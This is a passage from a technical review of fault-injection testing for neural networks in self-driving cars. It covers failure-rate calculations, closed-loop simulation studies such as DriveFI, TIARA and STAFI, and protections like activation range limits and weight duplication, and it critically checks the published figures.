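The thesis's overall failure rates contain an error. They should count every test that fails at least one measure, so the overall total can't be smaller than the total for any single measure. But for the same pattern in the city video, the overall total is 42 failures, while lane-line IoU alone has 73. The true rate by that definition is at least 19%, not the reported 10.9%. The abstract also lists the "row" pattern among the most harmful, but it ranks fourth of five in the tables.

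In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues collected estimates of the probability that one transient error corrupts the output for one image. The estimates range from 0.092% for a network that controls driving to 1.62% for NiN in 32-bit floating point. They conclude that convolutional networks are naturally very resilient, but acknowledge that the studies used different fault models and formats. For example, the estimate is 1.04% for VGG16 in a 32-bit fixed-point format and 0.15% for VGG19, a very similar network, in 8-bit integers. The difference may have little to do with the networks.

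A layer ranking compares how harmful an average fault is in each layer, but the number of harmful faults also depends on how often faults occur there. Tiny YOLO's largest layer has almost 11,000 times as many weights as its first, so particles hit it far more often. Even if a fault in the first layer were ten times as likely to be critical, the largest layer would have about 1,100 times as many critical weight faults.

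### From a probability to a failure rate

Injection gives the probability that a fault is critical once it has happened. To find out how often critical faults will happen, the tester multiplies three numbers:

failure rate = raw fault rate per bit × number of bits × probability that a fault is critical

If different parts of the chip have different probabilities, the tester calculates a rate for each part and adds them up. Li and colleagues did this for Eyeriss, an accelerator whose design is public. They estimated a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for a 16-nanometre chip by extrapolating from measurements of an older, 28-nanometre process. The chip's main buffer, scaled to the newer process, holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. Bit flips in it therefore occur at a rate of

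6.125 × 20.49 = 125.5 FIT

For ConvNet, 69.70% of the injected flips in this buffer changed the top label, which gives

125.5 × 0.697 = 87.5 FIT

This is well above the 10 FIT that the study cites as the limit for the entire chip. The same buffer gives very different rates for other networks:

| Network | Flips that change the top label | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 87.5 FIT |
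| AlexNet | 0.16% | 0.20 FIT |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 0.09 FIT |
| NiN | 0.03% | 0.04 FIT |

The ConvNet figure is surprisingly high. Each value has 16 bits, ten of them for the fraction. Even if every flip in the other six bits changed the label, that would be only 37.5% of all flips. To reach 70%, flips that change a value by as little as 0.03 would have to change the label nearly every time. The low figures are also uncertain. With 3,000 injections, 0.03% is a single critical fault, with a 95% interval of about 0.001% to 0.19%. NiN's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.23 FIT, even if the raw rate were exact.

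The bit count also needs checking. In the study's projection to 16 nanometres, Eyeriss has 1,344 computing units, each with 3.52 kilobytes of memory for weights. For ConvNet, 66.37% of bit flips in this memory changed the top label, so the formula gives about 503 FIT, but the published result is 62.74. The two results differ by a factor of eight, the same factor by which the study scaled the chip, which suggests that only one calculation included the scaling.

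YOLOP's weights occupy 254 million bits, or 242 megabits. If a car kept them in unprotected memory with the same raw rate, flips would occur at about 4,970 FIT, or one per 200,000 hours of operation. If 0.5% of flips were critical, the failure rate would be about 25 FIT. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers would cut the rate of flips to a quarter, though it could also change the probability that a flip is critical. The calculation requires a separate raw rate for weights in DRAM, and one based on wear and manufacturing defects for permanent faults.

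A campaign without any critical faults still leaves a limit above zero. With the upper bound of 0.018% calculated earlier for 16,640 harmless injections into YOLOP, the failure rate could still be as high as

4,970 × 0.00018 = 0.9 FIT

This limit includes only the sampling error, not the uncertainty in the raw rate or the fault model.

The probability used in the formula depends on how long the fault lasts. A flipped activation affects one image, so the formula uses the probability that the fault corrupts the result for a randomly chosen image. A flipped weight can stay wrong for the rest of the drive, so the formula uses the probability that it causes harm at least once before the software reloads the weights. In the ResNet18 experiment described earlier, these probabilities were 2.5% and 5.0%, so using the per-image figure for weight faults would halve the calculated failure rate.

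Li and colleagues' formula also assumes that every bit of a buffer is in use. If a buffer holds useful data only half of the time, about half of the flips hit data that the network will never read, so the failure rate is half as high. Testers who inject faults only into data in use therefore need to multiply the calculated rate by the fraction of time the buffer holds useful data. This correction is unnecessary if they inject at random times and places across the whole buffer, because the measured failure probability already accounts for unused memory.

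A FIT rate describes one system, so a fleet's rate is proportional to the number of cars on the road. At 1 FIT per car, a car that never stopped would have one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average. If 268 million such cars were all running, they would accumulate 268 million hours of operation every hour, and the average time between failures would be

1,000,000,000 / 268,000,000 = 3.7 hours

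This means one failure somewhere in the fleet every 3.7 hours, or about every 3.7 days if each car ran for only one hour a day. A 2022 paper describes the 3.7-hour figure as a fault "per car", which would mean 268 million times as many failures.

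## Testing the effect on the moving vehicle

The failure rates in the previous section measure how often the network's output is wrong. A wrong output becomes dangerous only if it makes the car move wrongly, which depends on the controller, the speed and the traffic. Testers measure this in closed-loop simulation, where the network's output steers a simulated car and so changes the next camera image.

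### Why large errors can be harmless and small ones dangerous

A wrong activation usually affects only one frame. At 100 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between frames. The steering motor can turn the wheel only part of the way towards the wrong angle before the next frame produces a correct angle and the controller steers back.

Other parts of the system also compensate for errors. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* reports tests of self-driving software that combines several sensors, tracks objects over time and smooths its commands. Faults in the graphics processor occasionally made the software misclassify an object for up to eight frames in a row (about a second at 7.5 frames per second), but the car stayed safe.

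A wrong weight can shift the computed lane centre by the same amount in every frame. The controller can't correct this error, because it steers until the measured offset from the lane centre is zero. If the shift is half a metre to the left, the controller will keep the car half a metre left of the true centre. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres of space on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane, so a steady error of 90 centimetres would put its wheels over the line. A larger error that changes direction from frame to frame might do less harm.

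Checks that catch absurd errors can also miss plausible ones. OpenPilot alerts the driver and releases control if its planner cannot find a feasible path. Schmedding and colleagues saw this alert in 19.8% of simulated drives with random double flips, but in only 4.0% of drives with flips in the 50 weights they ranked most important. Yet the drives in the second group had far more hazards.

Researchers also tested Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system for autonomous driving that represents its intended path as five points. In one left turn, a fault displaced a single point. The controller fitted a curve to all five points, including the displaced one, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. The fault was in a branch of the network that is active only in left turns, so it would have had no effect on a straight road.

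The traffic determines how much error the car can tolerate. In an example from *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a car was driving at 33.5 metres a second when another vehicle changed lanes in front of it, reducing the distance to spare after an emergency stop from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking could no longer prevent a crash. The same fault would probably have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

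### Measuring harm to the vehicle

| Measure | Definition | Example of a harm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure | How far the car leaves its lane | 0.1 metres past the line, above a set speed |
| Collision | Contact with the vehicle ahead, or with a vehicle or object at the side | Any contact |
| Headway | Distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed | 2.5 seconds or less while the gap is closing |
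| Safety potential | Free distance minus stopping distance | Zero or less |
| Lateral acceleration | Sideways acceleration | 1.5 times the maximum in the golden run |
| Equivalent acceleration | Sideways and lengthwise acceleration combined and weighted for comfort, as in the standard ISO 2631 | 0.315 m/s², where discomfort begins |
| Time to hazard | Time from the injection to the first hazard | None; a shorter time leaves the driver less chance to react |

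In a steady bend, the lateral acceleration is *v*² / *R*, where *v* is the speed and *R* the radius of the path. Doubling the speed quadruples the acceleration, so a steering error that is uncomfortable in town can send a car off course on a motorway.

The limit used to define a failure can change the result severalfold. With double bit flips in OpenPilot's 50 highest-ranked weights, the car touched or crossed a lane line in 62.5% of drives, but it went far enough over the line to count as a hazard in only 16.3%. The car also crossed a line in 10% of the fault-free drives, so the 62.5% includes some ordinary driving errors.

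Time to hazard exists only for drives that end in a hazard, so its average is meaningful only alongside the number of hazards. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 13.9 seconds for random flips at random times, but at most 1.5% of those drives counted toward that average.

### AVFI and DriveFI

In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues describe an early tool for closed-loop injection. It connects to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and can corrupt camera images, network weights and control commands, or delay the commands. The tool records how many trips the car completes, its traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from the injection to the first violation.

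In their preliminary experiments, Jha and colleagues delayed the network's output by up to 30 frames, or two seconds. Violations per kilometre rose significantly, although the network had computed every output correctly. A campaign that only changes values would miss this kind of failure, which could result from an overloaded or partly defective processor.

Several of the same researchers then built DriveFI, the tool behind *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. Its guided search, mentioned earlier, works as follows:

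1. Record a fault-free drive, including the outputs of the software's modules in every frame.
2. For each frame, assume one wrong output, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. DriveFI has 41 such fault types.
3. Use a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how the outputs influence each other, to predict the car's next speed and direction.
4. Calculate the safety potential from the prediction. If it was positive without the fault and is zero or less with it, add the fault to a list.
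5. Simulate the listed faults one at a time to see whether they really cause a hazard.

On three drives with Apollo, a self-driving system from Baidu, the first four steps produced 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours. The simulations took another 54 hours and confirmed 460 of them. A hazard meant coming within a metre of an obstacle or moving more than 80 centimetres from the lane centre. About 95% of the confirmed hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

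The confirmed faults belonged to only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically those in which a pedestrian first appeared or the car began to brake. A fault injected at a random time would therefore miss these frames about 99 times out of 100. DriveFI found no critical faults in one of the three drives, which had no vehicle ahead or behind in the same lane.

The random baseline consisted of 5,000 injections over several weeks, and none led to a hazard. If they were a fair sample of the possible faults, less than about 0.06% of those faults would be hazardous. However, the baseline combines different kinds of faults and two driving systems. For example, the random faults in the graphics processor were tested only on NVIDIA's DriveAV, while the guided search ran only on Apollo.

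Testing all 41 fault types in each of the 2,400 frames of one drive would take 615 days at nine minutes per run. The paper also states the figure of 272 days mentioned earlier, but its own calculation gives 615.

In the terms used here, DriveFI's guided search injects errors rather than faults, so it doesn't show how often a hardware fault would produce full throttle. Of the 2,400 tests that flipped bits in the results of a graphics processor's instructions, 1.9% changed a driving command and none caused a hazard. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software, which the paper assumes backup systems would handle.

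### TIARA: testing every weight, then driving with the worst faults

Hegde and colleagues call their method TIARA (Two-steps IntegrAted Reliability Assessment). The first step is the campaign on still images described earlier, which flipped one bit in each of YOLOP's 7.94 million weights and used three frames per scene. The second step simulated a complete drive with each of the 1,000 flips per scene that had moved the computed lane centre furthest. In these drives, the lane centring system steered the vehicle at 12 km/h.

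The table gives the share of the 1,000 preselected faults that exceeded each harm limit. For steering and lateral acceleration, the limit was 1.5 times the maximum in the golden run. For comfort, it was an equivalent acceleration of 0.315 m/s².

| Weather | Road | Lateral acceleration | Steering wheel angle | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Straight | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Daylight | Winding | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
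| Daylight | Vehicle cutting in | 44.4% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Night | Straight | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Night | Winding | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Night | Vehicle cutting in | 66.0% | 70.2% | 4.0% |
| Rain | Straight | 7.6% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Rain | Winding | 39.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Rain | Vehicle cutting in | 44.8% | 35.1% | 0.6% |

The car left its lane in only a few of these drives: two in daylight, three at night and nine in rain. Hegde and colleagues attribute the higher number in rain to the faults combined with water droplets on the simulated camera. If rain and daylight were equally dangerous, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the effect of rain is plausible but not firmly established.

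They report that 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults caused critical system failures, meaning lane changes. These percentages correspond to two and nine lane changes in 1,000 drives. But each weather condition had three roads and therefore 3,000 drives, so if the counts cover all three roads, the range is 0.07% to 0.3%. Either way, the percentages apply only to faults selected for their large effect, about one in 8,000 of those tested in the first step, and not to YOLOP's weights in general.

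A short test can miss a persistent fault. In one drive, the flipped weight was present from the start, but its main effect appeared only after 6.75 seconds, so a test that stopped after five seconds would have classified the fault as harmless. When the effect appeared, the computed lane centre jumped, and the controller turned the steering wheel to 45 times the fault-free angle. The car was furthest off course at 9.15 seconds, after which the controller corrected most of the deviation.

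The results also differ by layer. On still images of the winding road and the vehicle cutting in, many of the largest errors came from YOLOP's backbone. In the closed-loop drives, the controller corrected most backbone errors, and faults in the head had the most serious effects on the car. An engineer who protected only the layers that ranked highest on still images might miss the layers whose faults affect the car most.

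#### Limits below the normal variation

Some of the high percentages for steering and lateral acceleration may be ordinary variation. To check the first step, Hegde and colleagues also drove in daylight with 200 faults that had changed nothing on the still images. Some of these drives exceeded the 1.5-fold limits as well:

| Road | Lateral acceleration, golden run | Limit | Highest value with a masked fault |
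|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.09 m/s² | 0.135 m/s² | 0.14 m/s² |
| Winding | 0.27 m/s² | 0.405 m/s² | 0.46 m/s² |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0.06 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² | 0.37 m/s² |

The most likely explanation is that two drives always differ slightly, even without an effective fault. A limit based on a single golden drive is then too strict, especially when that drive needed little steering. In the scene where a vehicle cut in at night, the steering limit was 0.075 radians, or about 4 degrees at the wheel. The 70.2% for that scene still reflects a real effect, because the wheel turned by more than 1.5 radians in about 60% of the drives.

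The DriveFI study used 50 golden (fault-free) runs per scene. A tester can do the same and set the limit above the highest value from those runs, or use a fixed physical limit, such as the distance to the lane line.

#### What three frames can miss

The selection of the worst 1,000 faults depends on three frames per scene. On the straight road, the largest error in those frames was 4.1 centimetres. With the look-ahead distance of 10 metres and steering ratio of 15 assumed earlier, this error would turn the steering wheel by about 3.5 degrees. In the daylight drives on the same road, however, faults turned it by up to 8.02 radians, or 460 degrees, which would require an error of almost 6 metres. The large errors must have appeared in frames that the first step didn't include, or after the car had drifted and its view of the road had changed.

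Some faults outside the top 1,000 could therefore be dangerous too. Hegde and colleagues tested 200 faults that caused small but visible errors on the still images, and none turned the wheel beyond 1.26 radians. This supports the ranking, but even if the 200 faults were a random sample, up to 1.5% of the discarded faults could still be harmful, or 15,000 in every million.

They also compared TIARA with random sampling, using 1,692 flips for each method. In this test, TIARA's faults came from the sensitive layers instead of the top 1,000. The two methods found similar shares of critical faults. On the winding road, for instance, 58.9% of TIARA's faults and 55.2% of the random ones had a critical effect on steering. These figures must be based on a different limit from the 0.5% in the table above, so the comparison supports the conclusion that the methods agree, but not any particular share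 of critical faults.

#### The computing time saved

The first step took 6,617 processor core-hours for all nine scenes, and the drives took another 33. Driving through every scene with every flip would have taken 264,430 to 287,856 core-hours, so TIARA is 39.8 to 43.3 times as fast. The paper's abstract gives 43.2 and its text gives a range of 39.8 to 42.3, probably because two digits were swapped.

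The time needed for the first step is a larger uncertainty. The reported total implies a third of a second per flip, but the paper's table of computing times gives one second. At one second, the saving would be only about 13-fold. Both this figure and the reported saving are relative to an exhaustive campaign. A random sample of a few thousand drives takes much less computing time than TIARA, although it would probably miss the rarest dangerous faults.

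#### Emergency lane keeping

Hegde and colleagues tested a second function, emergency lane keeping, at 60 km/h. The simulated car drifted sideways at 0.3 metres a second, and the function was supposed to steer it back when a front corner came within half a metre of the lane boundary. At that rate of drift, the function had less than two seconds to act. Two high-ranked faults led to a lane change, but no low-ranked fault did.

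Emergency lane keeping uses YOLOP's lane centre both to determine when to act and to calculate the correction. A single fault can therefore disable the function and corrupt its steering correction. If ordinary lane centering uses the same network, emergency lane keeping is not an independent backup for it.

### What the hardware-in-the-loop check settles

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real electronics exchange signals with a simulated road. Hegde and colleagues ran the neural network YOLOP on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles, and the steering controller on a separate real-time computer. A workstation simulated the road, the camera and the car. The three computers communicated over Ethernet. YOLOP and the controller ran ten times a second instead of twenty.

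The researchers tested five high-ranked and five low-ranked faults in daylight. The table's column for steering shows the root mean square (RMS) of the wheel angle, an average that gives large angles more weight.

| Faults | Steering, simulation | Steering, HIL | Lane changes, simulation | Lane changes, HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked | 0.52 rad | 0.56 rad | 0 | 0 |
| High-ranked | 0.53 rad | 0.63 rad | 2 | 2 |

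The lane changes also occurred with an embedded processor, a slower frame rate and real communication delays, so they are unlikely to have been an artefact of running everything on one workstation. The average steering angle agreed less well between the two setups, differing by 19% for the high-ranked faults.

Ten faults are too few to validate the percentages for daylight, let alone those for night and rain. The five high-ranked faults are also unusual, because their average steering angle in simulation was almost the same as that of the five low-ranked faults. In the larger check, the averages for 200 high-ranked faults were four to over thirty times those for the low-ranked ones, depending on the road.

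The HIL test also used software to inject the faults, so it doesn't show how often such flips would occur in the Jetson's memory or whether error correction would catch them. The test still simulated the camera, tyres and steering motor.

### STAFI: searching for the worst bits and the worst moment

Zhao and colleagues' method, STAFI (SpatioTemporal-Aware Fault Injection), aims to cause as many hazards as possible by flipping two bits in OpenPilot's network. STAFI has five targets for the bit search described earlier: speeding up, steering left, steering right, speeding up while steering left, and speeding up while steering right.

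A second component decides when to replace the intact network with the corrupted one. It monitors the simulated drive and applies these rules:

- Trigger an acceleration fault if the headway is at or below a limit, such as 2.5 seconds, and the car is approaching the vehicle ahead.
- Trigger a steering fault if the car is close to the lane line on that side and its speed is above a set value.

Each drive began at 35 miles an hour, or 15.6 metres a second, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The initial headway was therefore 3.2 seconds, and the acceleration rule applied once the gap shrank to 39 metres. The four scenes were a bend, slowing down at a junction, a full stop for an obstacle, and a vehicle cutting in. Five targets in four scenes, with 20 repetitions each, gave 400 drives in CARLA.

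| Target of the search | Lane departure | Unsafe headway | Collision ahead | Side collision | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 32.5% | 60.0% | 43.8% | 0% | 4.7 s |
| Steer left | 85.0% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 85.0% | 2.2 s |
| Steer right | 100% | 15.0% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.3 s |
| Speed up and steer left | 87.5% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 7.0 s |
| Speed up and steer right | 75.0% | 52.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 3.5 s |
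| **All 400 drives** | **76.0%** | **42.3%** | **24.5%** | **61.0%** | **3.6 s** |

The lane departure rate was 76%, compared with 1% both for random flips and without faults. The 76% is an average over the five targets, so a different mix of targets would change it. For the two pure steering targets alone, it would be 92.5%.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of drives suggests. The search runs on recorded images and produces one result per target, so the 400 drives seem to involve only five pairs of flipped bits, each tested 80 times. The drives show convincingly that these flips are dangerous, but they give little indication of how many other dangerous pairs exist.

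Choosing which bits to flip mattered much more than choosing when to flip them. With random injection times, the rate of lane departures fell only to the 68% mentioned earlier, and unsafe headway still occurred in 31% of drives. A flipped bit in a weight stays in memory, so it is usually still there when a dangerous situation arises. Timing matters more for DriveFI's errors, which last a single frame.

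Zhao and colleagues say that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best alternative. They get this number by adding the rates of unsafe headway and lane departure (42.25 + 76) and dividing by the same sum for the alternative (3 + 1). A drive with both hazards counts twice, and the alternative flipped only sign bits, so the ratio overstates the benefit of STAFI's search.

### Old software and missing drivers

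Most of STAFI's results come from OpenPilot 0.8.9, an old version. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, but used only two of the four scenes and only the acceleration target. The car left its lane in 50% of drives and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. Neither happened without faults, and there were no side collisions. The weakness is therefore not limited to the old version, but 40 drives per method are too few for a precise comparison.

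STAFI's results also don't include any takeovers by the driver who is supposed to supervise OpenPilot. Schmedding and colleagues, whose earlier experiment STAFI builds on, recorded when OpenPilot returned control to the driver. Their method, Taylor-guided injection, selects weights by the importance score described earlier. They loaded the corrupted network at the start of each drive and let the car follow a curved road in cloudy weather.

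| Event | No fault | Random weights | Top 500 weights | Top 50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line touched or crossed | 10% | 23.4% | 29.6% | 62.5% |
| Lane departure hazard | 0% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| Unsafe headway | 0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| Collision | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Control returned to driver | 0% | 21.4% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

Even with faults in the top 50 weights, only 0.5% of drives (one in 200) ended in a collision, compared with 85.5% in STAFI's experiment. STAFI's stronger bit search and more difficult traffic explain part of this gap, but Schmedding and colleagues also attribute it to the driver alerts. With LBC, which has no alerts, every drive that led to a hazard also led to an accident.

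They count returning control to the driver as a successful defence, which assumes that the driver reacts in time. In STAFI's "steer right" drives, the first hazard came after 1.3 seconds on average. A driver who needed two seconds to look up and take the wheel would usually have been too late. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) also points out that human supervisors often respond late and become less alert over time.

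A tester can account for the driver's reaction by repeating each dangerous drive with a simulated takeover, for example one, two and four seconds after the alert. Drives without an alert need to be counted separately, because the driver would have to notice the problem from the car's movement alone.

### How realistic the simulated drives are

Hegde and colleagues argue that simulators such as CARLA often oversimplify how a vehicle moves. They used SCANeR, a commercial simulator that carmakers use to develop driver assistance systems. Its vehicle and sensor models are more detailed, but its results need checking too. A car with a turning radius of 5 metres can reach a steady lateral acceleration of only 2.2 m/s² at 12 km/h. The peaks in the nine scenes, however, ranged from 5.6 to 13.9 m/s², or up to 1.4 times the acceleration of gravity. These peaks may be brief jolts or numerical spikes,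 or the car may have driven faster than stated. Until the cause is known, the lane changes are better evidence than the peak accelerations.

The camera images are another source of uncertainty, because both OpenPilot studies selected weights using real driving footage but ran the drives on computer-generated images. A weight may therefore matter more or less in CARLA than on real roads, for which OpenPilot's network is meant. In one of the studies, the vehicle touched or crossed a line in 10% of fault-free drives, which could be a sign that the network performs less well on the artificial images.

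To check the simulator, a tester can record a real drive, recreate it in simulation, and compare the network's estimates of the lane centre in the two, with no faults injected. If the estimates normally differ by 20 centimetres, a simulated fault effect of 10 centimetres has little meaning.

### Why 76% and 0.9% do not contradict each other

STAFI's 76% is not directly comparable with TIARA's 0.2% to 0.9%. TIARA starts with one candidate flip per weight, ranks the flips by their effect on three images, and measures how many of the worst 1,000 cause a full lane change. STAFI looks for two flips that move the path in a chosen direction and activates them when the car is vulnerable. It also counted a departure from the lane as harm, and the car in its experiment drove more than four times as fast as in TIARA's.

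Both methods deliberately avoid random faults, so neither percentage is an on-road failure rate. The results are useful for finding weaknesses and choosing difficult cases to retest after a design change.

The random drives by Schmedding and colleagues are closer to what the failure-rate formula requires. Six of the 1,000 drives led to a lane departure hazard, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%. This result applies only to double flips in one weight, on one curved road. To calculate a failure rate, an engineer would also need to know how often such double flips occur and how often the car would continue driving after the memory reported them.

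A random closed-loop campaign can be practical, because 3,000 drives take about 11 hours at the 13.3 seconds per drive that Hegde and colleagues measured. If none of the drives ends in a lane departure, the upper limit on the lane departure rate is 0.1% for the tested mix of roads and weather.

### Injecting errors between perception and control

The experiments so far depend on a particular network. Nascimento and colleagues instead change the information that the perception system passes to the controller, whatever sensors or network produced it. They call the resulting wrong perceptions hallucinations and define six types: missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays, gradual shifts of an object's position along a line, and gradual shifts by an angle.

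In one study, self-driving cars crossed a junction without traffic lights in 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Five of the six error types significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, linear drift, did not measurably increase collisions, but it reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles. Counting only collisions would have missed this loss of safety margin.

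This approach is fast and lets engineers test a controller before the network is finished. It also covers phantom objects, which some older perception error models cannot create because they only modify objects that exist in the simulated scene. However, because it starts from the error, it doesn't show whether any hardware or training fault would cause that error.

A tester can fill this gap by combining two campaigns. Suppose that in the first, 0.1% of random bit flips injected into the network make it lose the vehicle ahead for at least a second, and that in the second, injecting such a loss at the controller's input leads to a collision in 20% of drives. The probability of a collision is then 0.02% per bit flip. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the losses injected in the second campaign have the same durations and occur in the same situations as those in the first. If the network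 mostly loses vehicles that are close and partly hidden, a collision rate averaged over all vehicles would give the wrong result.

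## Adding protection and repeating the injection

An injection campaign shows which layers, bits or weights cause most of the critical outcomes. Engineers can protect those parts first, then repeat the campaign on the changed system. The results are comparable only if both campaigns use the same faults, images and harm limit.

### Planning the comparison

A before-and-after comparison takes five steps:

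1. Run the first campaign and save the fault list, the random seeds, the images and the outcome of every injection.
2. Rank the parts of the network by how much they contribute to the failure rate.
3. Add the protection and run the protected system without faults. Record its accuracy, running time, memory use and every alarm.
4. Inject the saved faults again and compare the outcomes one by one.
5. Inject new random faults, including faults in the protection itself, on images that nobody used to tune it.

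The fault-by-fault comparison in step 4 can reveal faults that the protection has made critical. If a protection makes 60 critical faults harmless but 20 harmless faults critical, the total number of critical faults falls by 40, and the 20 new ones can't be seen from the totals alone.

For step 2, *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the probability that a fault occurs while the chip computes a feature map by the probability that such a fault changes the network's answer. It estimates the first probability from the map's share of all multiplications, so a large map can rank first even if an average fault in it is less likely to change the answer than one in a smaller map.

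The tester can produce the ranking with fewer injections by measuring how far each fault moves the output instead of counting changed labels. For ResNet50, this measure gave almost the same ranking with 256 injections per feature map as with 2,048. For a lane detector, the tester could measure how far each fault shifts the computed lane centre.

### Limiting activations to their normal range

Single bit flips in floating-point numbers do most of their harm by producing enormous values. *Ranger* (2020), by Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, describes a simple way to limit these values. Engineers run the fault-free network on training images and record the smallest and largest activations in each layer. They then add a step that replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. If the limits are 0 and 45 and a fault turns an activation into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the next layer receives 45.

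The study injected faults into the same networks with and without these limits:

| Network | Wrong outputs before | Wrong outputs after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% | 97% |
| Comma.ai, a steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 98% |
| Dave, a steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 64% |

With the limits in place, the number of faults that cause a wrong output in the Comma.ai network falls from about 2,498 to 49 out of 10,000. In Dave, which also computes a steering angle, 735 remain, so an engineer can't assume that a result for one steering network applies to another. The limits added 0.53% to the computation and did not change the accuracy without faults. However, the campaign did not inject faults into the last layer, where an error goes directly into the steering angle and no later layer can reduce it.

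An out-of-range activation can also serve as an alarm. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped single bits in three image classifiers. At least 98.9% of the wrong labels came with an out-of-range activation. In VGG-16, however, 18% of the alarms caused by flipped activations occurred on images the network still classified correctly.

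The value that replaces an out-of-range activation also matters. Geissler and colleagues compared Ranger's method with Clipper, which sets these values to zero, and Backflip, which estimates the original value from the size of the error. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸, while flipping the next bit multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. If an activation exceeds its upper limit by more than a factor of 2⁶⁴, the highest bit must have flipped. The original value was then below 2, so Backflip replaces the activation with 0. If the activation exceeds the limit by a smaller factor, Backflip replaces it with 2 or with the limit itself.

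For weight faults, Clipper and Backflip reduced wrong labels more than 50-fold, to about 1% or less. Ranger's method was much less effective, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, probably because a wrong weight corrupts much of a feature map, and moving all those values to the upper limit leaves a strong false signal across the map. Setting them to zero removes the signal, but in a pedestrian detector it could also erase a real feature.

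#### Wrong values within the range

These high detection rates apply to single flips in numbers with eight exponent bits. The lower limit in all three classifiers tested by Geissler and colleagues was zero, so a range check would miss the zeros that made up about half of the wrong values in the gate-level study by Tung and colleagues. It would also miss many flips in 8-bit integer weights. Both campaigns therefore need to include blocks of zeros and random values within the normal range, as well as single flips.

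NaNs need a separate check, because the comparison "larger than the limit" is false for a NaN. Geissler and colleagues counted infinities and NaNs separately and assumed that a backup system or a repeated computation would handle them. With ten weight faults at once, 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs still produced infinities or NaNs despite the range limits.

### Copying selected feature maps and weights

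HarDNN duplicates the filters of the highest-ranked feature maps and compares the two results. A difference signals a fault but doesn't show which copy is correct. On average across the networks in the study, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the wrong outputs. In SqueezeNet, a small classifier, duplicating enough maps to cover 90% of the errors required less than 30% more multiplications. The study calls this a tenfold improvement because a tenth of the errors remain undetected.

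Mahmoud and colleagues rightly ranked the maps on one set of images and checked the coverage on another. But they calculated the 90% by adding up the selected maps' vulnerabilities and assuming that the comparison catches every error in them, so engineers still have to inject faults into the duplicated network. They should include permanent faults, because a defective multiplier that computes both copies can give the same wrong result twice.

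Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Aspis*, protect individual weights. They rank the weights by the importance score that Schmedding and colleagues used to find dangerous faults in OpenPilot, store two extra copies of the top-ranked ones, and correct errors by majority vote. This can repair double flips, which common error-correcting memory only detects. The table shows the share of injections that caused misclassification in Inception v3, an image classifier:

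| Protection | Faults in random weights | Faults in the most important weights | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, two flipped bits | 2.7% | 65.4% | – |
| None, three flipped bits | 3.0% | 72.6% | – |
| Copies of the top 1% of weights | 2.48% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Copies of the top 10% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Copies of all weights | 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Range limits (Ranger) | 2.58% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

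The 0% for copies of the top 1% is not very informative, because the faults hit only the weights that have copies. Random faults hit the top 1% only once in a hundred injections, so even perfect copies can't lower the rate in the first column by more than one percentage point. Range limits removed 93% of the harmful outcomes in one column and almost none in the other. Testers therefore need to state which faults they injected when they report how well a protection works.

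The 65.4% is also hard to reconcile with the stated fault model, which flips two random bits of a 32-bit weight. In 253 of the 496 possible pairs, both bits are in the mantissa, and the weight changes by less than a factor of two. Such a small change in one of 21.8 million weights should hardly ever ruin the network, so the injected bits were probably not a uniform sample.

Copying all the weights increased running time by only 2.9% but took about 2.3 gigabytes of memory, because the chosen storage format records each weight's position as well as its value. Ordinary copies took 246 megabytes and had a reported 241% increase in running time, although the paper's percentages don't agree with its running times in hours. Both versions protect every weight, so the difference comes from the implementation.

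Aspis checks the copies once per batch, and the test used batches of 512 images. A car processes one frame at a time, so checking before every frame would require 512 times as many checks per image, and the measured running times don't apply. Checking every 20 frames would take less time but could let a corrupted weight affect the steering for a second.

### Checksums

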